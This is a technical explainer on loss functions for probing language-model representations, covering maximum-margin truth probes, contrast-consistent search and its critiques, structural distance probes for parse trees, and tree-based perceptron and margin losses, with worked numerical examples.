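A linear classifier can usually separate the training examples perfectly when the representations have many more dimensions than there are labeled examples, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out. This is typically possible even if the labels are random.

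On such data, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite best weights, just like the ranking loss, so the weights can grow forever.

Their direction does settle, however. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction. This is the direction of the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. For labels yᵢ of 1 and −1, and leaving out the offset, it is the solution to

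minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·hᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

A support vector machine (SVM) can solve this problem directly. Gradient descent reaches the same direction because each example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score moves further to the correct side. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to determine the direction almost entirely, whereas LDA and the mean difference use every example.

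The probe approaches its final direction very slowly. After t steps, the loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance from the final direction typically falls only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million would reduce the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but only halve the remaining distance. Two probes with almost no training loss can therefore have different directions because training stopped at different times. Soudry and colleagues also note that using Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, changes the final direction. A penalty of fixed strength generally leads to a different direction too.

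On separable data, logistic regression with a very small penalty finds a direction close to the SVM's, while the mean difference used by mass-mean probes can point somewhere else. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which compares four kinds of probe for truth, groups them differently. It classes SVMs and mass-mean probes as "geometry-oriented", and logistic regression and a small nonlinear network as "statistics-based".

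Marks and Tegmark use the maximum-margin result to explain why logistic regression can miss the direction in which a model represents truth. In a small version of their argument, a model represents truth along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature along (1, 1). The dataset contains six statements:

| Unrelated feature | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−0.5, −1) | (−1.5, −1) |
| 0 | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
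| 1 | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

The mean difference is (1, 0), which is the truth direction, but with a threshold of zero it classifies only four of the six statements correctly. The maximum-margin direction is (1, −1), which gives every true statement a score of 0.5 and every false one −0.5. It classifies all six correctly because it cancels the unrelated feature. But (1, −1) equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so moving a representation in this direction increases truth by two units and decreases the unrelated feature by one.

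This could explain what Marks and Tegmark found when they added probe directions to a model's representations of false statements. They trained the probes on statements about cities. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the mean-difference direction moved the model's answers 77% of the way toward those for true statements, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction, although the two probes were about equally accurate. In LLaMA-2-70B, the figures were 58% and 55%.

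### New datasets

A filter that cancels variation in one dataset may fail to do so in another. In the two-entry example, suppose the class averages remain the same but the correlation between the entries changes. The LDA direction fitted at a correlation of 0.9 then loses its advantage:

| Correlation in the new data | Mean difference | LDA direction from the old data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69% | 87% |
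| 0 | 69% | 64% |
| −0.9 | 69% | 61% |

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) found a similar weakness in practice. The experiments covered about 1,500 probes trained on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, with each probe tested on all the datasets. The measure, recovered accuracy, is a probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on the test dataset, capped at 100%.

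The probe that transferred best used the mean difference and recovered 92.8% on average. Most methods differed little, but LDA was clearly worse than the rest. In a reply to the study, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* also reported that LDA transferred less well than the mean difference, although it improved accuracy on data like the training set. In their own experiments, Marks and Tegmark used the LDA version only when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

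A change in correlations is one possible explanation for LDA's result, but poor estimates of Σ may also account for part of it. Each probe had 400 training questions, while the model's vectors have 5,120 entries, so the estimated Σ has no inverse and the software has to approximate one.

Recovered accuracy can also make transfer look better than it is. On a balanced dataset where the best probe is 60% accurate, random guessing would be 50% accurate and so recover 83% of the best probe's accuracy. This affects the overall scores more than the comparison between methods, since all of them were tested on the same datasets.

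### A loss without labels

Supervised probes depend on labels from people, which may be wrong or unavailable. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces the labels with the logical constraint that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one.

The method starts from yes-or-no questions and turns each into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", the pair is x⁺, the question followed by "Yes", and x⁻, the question followed by "No". The model computes a representation of each text. Since the most obvious difference between the two halves is the final word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" representations from each "Yes" representation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe with a logistic output then gives each half a probability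 p of being true. For each pair, the loss is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term measures consistency. The second measures confidence and prevents the probe from giving every text a probability of 0.5.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
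| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the loss does not determine which side means "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on each test set and reported the higher accuracy.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, although it used both halves of the pair as a single input. CCS was also robust to misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put incorrectly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

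### Other features that satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 otherwise. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

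p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The consistency term is then [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. The confidence term is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of the two values is always zero. The loss is therefore at its minimum, and the probe's answer to each question is h(q).

A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss, provided the loss is corrected to treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one, the new probe replaces p with 1 − p for both halves of the pair. The consistency term stays the same because the expression inside the square only changes sign, and the confidence term stays the same because of the correction.

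These theorems concern all possible functions, and a linear probe can compute only some of them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't establish that a linear probe can express an arbitrary property or that training would find it. When each representation has more entries than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually fit almost any set of answers to the training questions, but that is no reason to expect it to track the same property on new questions. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether CCS finds something other than truth in practice.

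Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both halves of each contrast pair. CCS then identified the sentiment of the reviews no better than chance. The runs differed only in the probe's starting weights, and in many of them CCS separated Banana from Shed perfectly.

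A probe that detected only the word "Banana" would give both halves of a pair the same probability and so have a high consistency loss. To get a low loss, the probe must combine the added word with the answer, for example by giving high scores to "positive" with "Shed" and "negative" with "Banana". A linear probe can do this only if the model already represents that combination linearly. Subtracting the averages for the two answers does not remove the combination.

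In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice about each review, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, and became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may have detected only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched, rather than tracking Alice's beliefs.

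Sentiment was still present in Chinchilla's representations. In plots of the representations' main directions of variation, the reviews split most prominently by Banana versus Shed, and less so by sentiment. Logistic regression with sentiment labels also did well, but this is weaker evidence because Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the training data, which a probe with enough input dimensions can fit even if the representations don't encode sentiment.

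The consistency term may contribute little to CCS's success. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variation and does not use logical consistency. Yet when Farquhar and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two halves of each pair, its answers agreed with those of CCS more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would predict. They also cite Emmons, who calculated from Burns and colleagues' results that PCA is 97–98% as effective as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

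CCS can still find truth when the two statements in each pair differ in little else. Marks and Tegmark trained it on simple statements about cities and their negations, and in the larger LLaMA-2 models it transferred to other datasets about as well as the supervised probes.

Burns also suggested that if only a few features satisfy the loss, researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of many people and groups. Each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so adding rules of logic to the loss would not necessarily separate them. Labels can rule out a belief that differs from the truth on the training questions, but they record what the labelers think is true, which may differ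 from what the model knows.

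## Pairwise distance losses: recovering a layout of points

Regression and classification losses compare each item's prediction with that item's own label. A pairwise distance loss compares the distance between two mapped representations with a target distance, such as the number of edges between two words in a parse tree. To fit these targets, a probe has to arrange all the words of a sentence so that the distance between every pair matches its target.

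### How the structural probe works

The best-known distance probe is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning fitted to BERT and to ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks. For a sentence of n words, fitting involves four steps:

1. A matrix B with k rows maps each representation hᵢ to a point Bhᵢ with k coordinates. The same B applies to every sentence.
2. The predicted distance between two words is the squared distance between their points, ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².
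3. The error for a pair is the absolute difference between this prediction and the tree distance dᵢⱼ.
4. The errors for all pairs are added up and divided by n², and the results are added over all sentences.

The probe therefore minimizes

Σ_sentences (1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ |dᵢⱼ − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

In the cat sentence, "cat" and "mat" are 3 edges apart. If their points differ by (1.2, −0.8, 0.9), the squared distance is 1.44 + 0.64 + 0.81 = 2.89 and the error is 0.11. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so if all fifteen pairs had an error of 0.5, the sentence would add 2 × 15 × 0.5 / 36 = 0.42 to the loss.

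The minimum spanning tree, which turns the predicted distances into a tree for a new sentence, plays no part in fitting B.

Since distances do not identify the root, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe for depth, with its own matrix B. It minimizes

Σ_sentences (1/n) Σᵢ |depthᵢ − ‖Bhᵢ‖²|

The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root. If two words are connected, the one with the greater predicted depth is the dependent.

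### The original results

Hewitt and Manning compared trained models with four baselines on the Penn Treebank. The first was the left-to-right chain. The second was ELMo's lowest layer, which gives each word a fixed vector computed from its letters. The third replaced each of these vectors with a weighted average over the sentence, where the weights halve with each position away from the word being replaced. The fourth passed the fixed vectors through a recurrent network of ELMo's size with random weights.

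| Representation | UUAS | DSpr | Root accuracy | Depth Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo, fixed vectors | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Weighted average | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Random recurrent network | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
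| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

The random network is the most useful comparison for ELMo because it has the same capacity and differs only in being untrained. Training raises UUAS by 17 points. The random network's trees were mostly the left-to-right chain with simple deviations.

Predicting a word's depth requires less context than predicting the distance between two words. Probes trained on fixed vectors identify the root in 54.3% of sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb, but they produce worse trees than the chain.

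Hewitt and Manning also varied k, the number of coordinates in the mapped space. Accuracy stopped improving at about 64 or 128 coordinates, although the representations have 768 or 1,024 entries.

### Why squared distance suits trees

Hewitt and Manning found that training worked better with squared distances than with plain ones, but did not explain why. Once a probe has been fitted, squaring its distances does not change the scores they used, because it preserves the order of the distances and therefore the spanning tree and the Spearman correlation. Squaring does change the loss, which depends on the values of the distances.

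Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, offered a geometric explanation. Put the root at the origin and give each edge its own step of length 1, at right angles to all the other steps. The position of a word is the sum of the steps on the path from the root. For the cat sentence, with perpendicular unit vectors e₁ to e₅, this gives:

| Word | Position | Squared length |
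|---|---|---|
| sat | 0 | 0 |
| cat | e₁ | 1 |
| The | e₁ + e₂ | 2 |
| on | e₃ | 1 |
| mat | e₃ + e₄ | 2 |
| the | e₃ + e₄ + e₅ | 3 |

The difference between "cat" and "mat" is e₁ − e₃ − e₄, and by Pythagoras its squared length is 3. For any two words, the steps that their paths from the root share cancel out and each remaining edge adds 1, so the squared distance equals the number of edges between them. The squared length of each word's vector also equals the word's depth, but only because the root is at the origin.

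Plain distance fails as soon as a word has three neighbors. In "The cat sat quietly on the mat", the words "cat", "quietly" and "on" all attach to "sat". Each should be 1 away from "sat" and 2 away from the other two. For "cat" and "quietly" to be 2 apart, "sat" must lie halfway between them, so "quietly" is directly opposite "cat". For the same reason, "on" is directly opposite "cat". "Quietly" and "on" are then at the same point, so their distance is 0 instead of 2.

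The original cat sentence avoids this problem because its tree is a single path ("The", "cat", "sat", "on", "mat", "the"), which fits on a straight line. Coenen and colleagues point out that plain distance can reproduce a tree's distances exactly only if the tree is a path.

They also proved that 2 is the smallest power that gives every tree an exact layout. With a power of 1.5, for example, a tree made of a center and five leaves has no exact layout. The leaves would have to be 2^(1/1.5) = 1.587 apart, but among any five points at distance 1 from a center, some pair is at most 1.581 apart. Powers above 2 also give every tree an exact layout, though Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of it.

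An exact layout of n words needs n − 1 dimensions, but an approximate one can use fewer, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. Suppose each edge is an independent Gaussian vector in d dimensions with an expected squared length of 1. The squared distance between two words m edges apart has mean m and standard deviation m√(2/d). With 128 dimensions, the standard deviation is 12.5% of the mean, so most edges are shorter than most two-edge paths. This is consistent with the finding that 64 or 128 coordinates suffice.

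BERT's layout differs systematically from the ideal. Using Hewitt and Manning's probe, Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of an edge ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation, where a perfect fit would give 1. They suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative aspect that dependency grammar lacks. The loss may also contribute, because it gives edges little weight.

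### Which pairs dominate the loss

In a sentence of 20 words, only 19 of the 190 pairs are edges, and the gradient reduces their influence further. Let Δ = hᵢ − hⱼ be the difference between two representations and d their tree distance. The gradient of the pair's error with respect to B is

±2BΔΔᵀ, with size 2‖BΔ‖‖Δ‖

Doubling Δ makes the gradient four times as large, so pairs with very different representations have the most influence. The size of the error does not appear in the formula, so a pair that is off by 0.1 changes B as much as it would if it were off by 5 in the same direction with the same BΔ.

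When the predictions are roughly right, ‖BΔ‖ is close to √d, so the gradient's size is about 2√d‖Δ‖. If their Δs are equally long, a pair nine edges apart therefore has a gradient three times as large as a pair joined by an edge. Suppose all the Δs in the 20-word sentence have the same length, and √d averages 2 over the 171 pairs not joined by an edge. The 19 edges then account for 19 / (19 + 2 × 171), or about 5%, of the summed gradient sizes. Their effect on B also depends on how much the gradients of different pairs cancel.

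Dividing by n² prevents long sentences from dominating. A sentence of 40 words would otherwise contribute 1,560 terms and a sentence of 10 words only 90, but the division gives the two nearly equal weight. Each edge then has a weight of 2/n², which is 0.02 in the short sentence and 0.00125 in the long one. An edge in a long sentence therefore affects the fit less than an edge in a short one, even though UUAS counts each as a full edge. One remedy is to give edges more weight. Another is to train on the tree itself, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues did.

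### Other penalties for the same distances

A researcher can keep the linear map and the labels and change only the penalty for each pair. Let μ = ‖BΔ‖² be the predicted distance and d the tree distance. Squared error gives the penalty (μ − d)². A Poisson likelihood treats d as a count with mean μ, which gives the penalty μ − d log μ. The table shows how fast each penalty rises with μ for three errors.

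| Penalty | Edge predicted as 2 | Distance 10 predicted as 11 | Distance 10 predicted as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Poisson | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

Squared error gives the most influence to large errors, which usually occur at long distances. The Poisson penalty is better suited to recovering edges because it depends on the error as a proportion of the prediction, so predicting twice the correct distance has the same effect on an edge as on a distance of 10. The penalty also rises without limit as μ approaches zero, which stops the probe from placing two different words at the same point.

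When a probe cannot tell pairs apart, the Poisson penalty, like squared error, favors their mean distance instead of the median.

A kernel changes the map instead of the penalty. It computes the distance between two words as if a fixed nonlinear function had first transformed their vectors. For a Gaussian kernel, κ = exp(−‖BΔ‖²), the squared distance is 2 − 2κ. Because this value never exceeds 2, the researcher has to rescale it to match tree distances.

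The Gaussian distance also always increases with ‖BΔ‖², so for any given B it puts distances in the same order, and produces the same spanning tree, as the linear probe. If such a kernel improved UUAS, it would be because training found a better B, and the improvement would not be evidence that the model encodes syntax nonlinearly. A polynomial kernel, by contrast, can find structure that no linear map can, because it multiplies entries of the representation together.

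Labels for pairs can also be much coarser than tree distances. Coenen and colleagues trained a linear map to bring together occurrences of a word with the same meaning and separate those with different meanings. Their loss was roughly the average cosine similarity (which depends only on the angle between two vectors) for different meanings minus the average for the same meaning. With no target value, the map pushed apart clusters that were already well separated. They solved this by keeping each average within 0.1 of its starting value. The resulting map raised the F1 score for identifying word meanings, which combines precision and recall, only slightly, from 71.1 to 71.5.

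### What the fitted map determines

The predicted distance depends on B only through the matrix A = BᵀB:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀA(hᵢ − hⱼ)

Two matrices B of the same shape give the same A exactly when they differ by a rotation or reflection. For representations with 1,024 entries, a square B has 1,048,576 free parameters, but A has only 524,800 because it is symmetric. The remaining 523,776 correspond to the choice of rotation, which the loss does not determine.

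Individual axes of the probe's space therefore have no meaning. Suppose a fitted probe maps the difference between a verb and its subject to (2, 0). Rotating this probe by 45° gives an equally good probe that maps the same difference to (1.41, 1.41). A researcher who saw only the first probe might conclude that its first axis encodes the relation between verbs and subjects, but the rotated probe spreads the difference evenly over both axes.

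The eigenvectors of A are the directions in the original representation that the probe stretches or shrinks independently, and the eigenvalues measure by how much. But the data determine A only for directions in which the representations vary. If no two words in any training sentence differ along some direction, the loss is the same whatever weight A gives that direction.

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) removes the undetermined rotation. Any matrix can be written as B = UDVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and D only scales the axes. U cancels in the distance formula. The probe therefore rotates each representation by Vᵀ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scaling weight. A penalty during training keeps V close to a rotation or reflection.

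This probe can compute the same distances as the original, but training it gives somewhat different results. The table shows Spearman correlations for BERT-large, including those for a version that learns the scaling weights without a rotation. The random trees test memorization, so their correlations are computed on the training data.

| Target | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe | Scaling only |
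|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic distance | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.513 |
| Syntactic depth | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.459 |
| Distance in random trees | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.149 |
| Depth in random trees | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.008 |

The orthogonal probe matches the original on syntax and memorizes random trees less well. Scaling alone does much worse on syntax, so the relevant directions do not line up with individual entries of BERT's vectors.

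The scaling weights also indicate how many dimensions a target needs. Most fell to almost zero in training, leaving 189 dimensions for syntactic distance and 137 for depth. Limisiewicz and Mareček then added a penalty on the weights to reduce these numbers further. With the strongest penalty, the depth probe used one dimension and kept a correlation of 0.822, while the distance probe used 14 and its correlation fell to 0.746. This difference is expected, because depth is one number per word, while an exact layout with perpendicular steps needs a dimension for every edge.

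They also trained one shared rotation for several targets, with separate scaling weights for each, and found syntactic information and information about word meaning in separate dimensions. The shared rotation is partly responsible for this separation. It forces the matrices A for all targets to have the same eigenvectors, so it can't exactly represent two targets whose main directions meet at an oblique angle. Even so, the correlation for syntactic distance fell only from 0.842 to 0.832 when the probe learned all the targets together.

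### Shapes other than trees

A distance loss can test any shape whose pairwise distances a researcher can write down. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) use this to compare possible shapes for dates, durations and other quantities. They scale the labels to run from 0 to 1, so that January 1 is 0 and December 31 is 1, and choose a distance formula for each shape. The table gives the target distances from January 1.

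| Shape | To April 1 | To July 1 | To December 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 0.77 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Their stated loss for a linear map W is

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

where x is the representation. Both distances are squared, so the plain distance between two points should equal the target. This puts great weight on distant pairs. Predicting 2 for a distance of 1 costs (4 − 1)² = 9, while predicting 11 for a distance of 10 costs (121 − 100)² = 441.

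Minimizing this loss directly takes a lot of computation, so Tiblias and colleagues use two steps instead. They first convert the target distances into coordinates with classical multidimensional scaling. They then use ridge regression to map each representation to the coordinates for its label, so the loss they minimize is pointwise.

Regression onto target coordinates shrinks the layout when the fit is imperfect. If a map fitted without regularization accounts for 80% of the variance in the target coordinates, the average squared distance between the mapped training points is 80% of its target value. A distance loss would penalize this shrinkage directly.

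The method also requires all items to share one layout. March 10 always has the same place on the circle, but a parse tree has a new layout in each sentence. Multidimensional scaling gives each of these layouts an arbitrary orientation, which regression would force the probe to reproduce. Hewitt and Manning's loss allows each sentence's layout to have any orientation.

To compare shapes, Tiblias and colleagues compute the stress S on new data. S is the sum of squared errors in the distances divided by the sum of the squared target distances. They report −log S, so higher is better. The table shows two of their tasks for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both use sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", but one prompt ends by asking who acted first and the other ends by asking who acted in a given season.

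| Shape | Who was first? | Who acted in this season? |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 6.31 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 6.55 |
| Circle | 2.27 | 6.52 |
| Discrete circle | 2.21 | 2.92 |
| Separate clusters | 0.46 | 6.85 |

The circle fits the dates best and clusters fit the seasons best, but several scores are close. Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 resamplings of the data to separate the leading shapes statistically.

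The season scores show a limit of the method. If a model forms four tight clusters whose centers don't lie in one plane, a linear map can move those centers to any four points, whether on a line, a semicircle or a circle. The high scores for most shapes are therefore better evidence that the clusters are tight than that they have a particular arrangement.

The discrete circle scores low because its target counts steps around the year, which puts neighboring seasons 1 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart. No four points can have all of these distances, for the same reason that plain distance fails for a center with three leaves. With equally common seasons, even perfectly tight clusters would score only about 2.9 in the layout that multidimensional scaling produces.

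With only two groups, the scores don't distinguish most of the shapes. When the question was about warm or cold months, every shape except the circle scored 6.31. The circle scored 0, presumably because its formula puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for binary properties.

They also tested the method on randomly reassigned labels. For durations, the score of a linear layout in the same Llama model fell from 2.17 to 0.47, so the map does not simply produce whatever shape the researcher requests. However, the method can only rank the shapes the researcher supplies, and the true shape may not be among them.

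### Distance and depth in reasoning tasks

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied distance and depth probes to language models solving problems about trees. The prompt contains a drawing of a binary tree with randomly numbered nodes, and the model must write out the shortest path from one node to another, or from one node to a second and then a third. The trees have three or seven nodes, with a maximum depth of 1 or 2. The probes use the model's vectors at the node numbers in its final answer.

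The researchers first reduce the vectors to their ten main directions of variation. The distance probe then maps them to two to five dimensions and minimizes the squared error of the plain distance. It gives rare distances more weight, which partly corrects the imbalance between edges and other pairs. The depth probe is a ridge regression with a single direction.

The largest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, solved 88.5% of the problems. Its best distance probe had a mean squared error of 0.40, or a typical error of 0.63 edges. Using five dimensions instead of two made almost no difference. The depth probe was weaker, with a correlation of 0.37 at the best layer.

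Part of the error in distance may come from using plain instead of squared distances. No layout can exactly match the plain distances in an answer that visits a node and three of its neighbors, such as its parent and two children, though a layout can match them when the answer follows a single path.

Dawes and colleagues then tested the probes, without refitting them, on trees with a maximum depth of 3 or 4. They also fitted new probes to two less artificial tasks, GSM8K and two kinds of tree question from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical reasoning. For GSM8K, a language model judged which steps of a worked solution depended on which earlier steps. The table gives the best correlations, except in the first row, which describes the range over layers.

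| Test data | Data used to fit the probes | Distance | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper trees | Shallow trees | High in middle and late layers | About 0.2–0.3 |
| GSM8K, reasoning model | GSM8K | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K, chat model | GSM8K | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| HiBench | HiBench | 0.371 | 0.911 |

Distance transferred to the deeper trees better than depth did. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a probe can infer distance from the relative positions of two nodes, while depth requires a stable reference to the root. The losses support this explanation. If the model uses different directions for the edges of different trees, the distances between nodes can stay the same, but no single direction will measure depth in all of them. Depth was also difficult to recover from the shallow trees, so its low correlation on the deeper trees is only partly a failure of transfer.

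The distance probe's success on deeper trees is also limited to relative distances. Its squared error rose considerably, but the correlation stayed high because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale. The probe was trained only on distances of up to 4, and two nodes in a tree of depth 4 can be 8 edges apart.

Depth was easier to recover than distance on GSM8K and HiBench, so distance is not always the easier target. The researchers trained new probes for each task, so these results do not show that a fitted probe transfers. The design of the probes may explain part of the gap on HiBench. Even with squared distances, five dimensions can exactly lay out at most six nodes, while depth needs only one direction. Plain distances add further error wherever a tree branches. But a probe with both limits can still place distant nodes further apart than neighbors, so these limits probably do not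 account for the whole difference between 0.371 and 0.911. Refitting the distance probe with squared distances and more dimensions would show how much of the difference they explain.

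## Tree losses: recovering which points are connected

A tree loss trains a probe to recover the tree's edges, which UUAS counts, rather than all the pairwise distances. During training, it decodes a tree from the probe's current distances and compares that tree with the correct one.

### The structured perceptron loss

Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the structural probe's map and replaced its loss with one from a 2005 dependency parser, a program that predicts the grammatical tree of a sentence. They call the result a parser. Its loss is the structured perceptron loss, so "perceptron probe" is a clearer name here. If dᵢⱼ is the predicted distance between words i and j, and T is the correct tree, the loss for a sentence is

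Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈T dᵢⱼ − min over all trees T′ of Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈T′ dᵢⱼ

The first sum is the length of the correct tree. The second is the length of the minimum spanning tree, which Prim's algorithm finds by starting from one word and repeatedly adding the shortest link to a word not yet in the tree. No tree is shorter than the minimum spanning tree, so the loss is never negative. It is zero when the correct tree is a minimum spanning tree.

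The published formula uses plain distances, but the examples below use squared distances, as the structural probe does.

### One update

Suppose a model represents each word of the cat sentence with two numbers: "The" at (−3, 0), "cat" at (−2, 0), "sat" at (−1, 0), "on" at (0, 0), "the" at (1, 0) and "mat" at (1, 1). The matrix B starts as the identity, so it leaves these points where they are. One update then has four steps:

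1. Prim's algorithm finds the shortest tree. It is the left-to-right chain, with five edges of length 1 and a total length of 5.
2. The correct tree joins "on" to "mat" instead of "the". That edge has length 2, so the correct tree has length 6 and the loss is 1.
3. The four edges that both trees share cancel, which leaves d(on, mat) − d(on, the). The differences between the representations are Δ₁ = (1, 1) for "on" and "mat" and Δ₂ = (1, 0) for "on" and "the". The gradient is 2B(Δ₁Δ₁ᵀ − Δ₂Δ₂ᵀ), a matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, 2).
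4. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient gives B the rows (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.8).

| Pair | In the correct tree? | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| on – mat | Yes | 2 | 1.00 |
| on – the | No | 1 | 1.04 |
| mat – the | Yes | 1 | 0.68 |
| The – cat, cat – sat, sat – on | Yes | 1 | 1.04 |

The correct tree is now shorter than the chain (4.80 versus 4.84), so the probe recovers all five edges and the loss is zero. All pairs share the same B, so every distance in the table changed, including those that had canceled.

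Only the edges on which the two trees disagree contribute to the gradient. If a probe gets three edges wrong in a 20-word sentence, the gradient comes from six pairs of words: the three wrong edges and the three correct edges it missed. A distance loss would normally use all 190 pairs.

Unlike the structural probe's loss, the perceptron loss doesn't correct for sentence length. Long sentences have more edges to get wrong, so they tend to have more influence on the perceptron probe.

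### Why B = 0 also gives a loss of zero

If every entry of B is zero, the probe maps all words to the same point, so every distance is zero. Every tree, including the correct one, then has length zero, and the loss is 0 − 0 = 0. This is the lowest possible loss, although the probe has learned nothing. Its UUAS would depend on how the software breaks ties.

The same weakness affects nonzero probes. Halving B divides every squared distance by four, which leaves the trees unchanged but cuts the loss to a quarter. A small gradient step therefore always shrinks B while the loss is positive. In the example, the sum of the squared entries of B fell from 2 to 1.72.

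This could affect which fitted probe is chosen. Hall Maudslay and colleagues chose the number of rows in B, the learning rate and the dropout rate by the loss on held-out sentences. For the perceptron probe, this criterion can select a setting that produces small distances over one that produces better trees. This would probably have lowered the perceptron probe's UUAS, so it is unlikely to explain why that probe had the higher UUAS.

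### Adding a margin

A margin requires the correct tree to be shorter than its competitors by a set amount. *Combining (second-order) graph-based and headed-span-based projective dependency parsing* (2021) uses a standard version, in which the required gap grows with the number of errors. Written for tree lengths ℓ, and counting only wrong edges as errors, the loss is

max over T′ of [ℓ(T) − ℓ(T′) + number of edges in T′ that are not in T]

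To compute it, the researcher subtracts 1 from the distance of every pair that is not a correct edge, then runs Prim's algorithm as before.

After the update above, the perceptron loss was zero, but the correct tree was only 0.04 shorter than the chain. With the margin, the distance between "on" and "the" counts as 0.04 instead of 1.04, so the chain again looks shorter than the correct tree and the loss is 0.96. Training continues until "on" is farther from "the" than from "mat" by at least 1.

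With the margin, B = 0 is also no longer a solution. Every wrong pair would count as −1 there, so for the cat sentence, a tree made entirely of wrong pairs would have length −5 and the loss would be 5. The gradient at B = 0 is still zero because it contains B as a factor, so training has to start from a nonzero B.

The margin loss is zero exactly when every unconnected pair is at least 1 further apart than each edge on the path between the two words. The true tree distances meet this condition, since edges have length 1 and all other distances are at least 2. A layout with edges of length 1 and every unconnected pair exactly 2 apart would also meet it, so the loss doesn't require the probe to distinguish a tree distance of 2 from a tree distance of 9.

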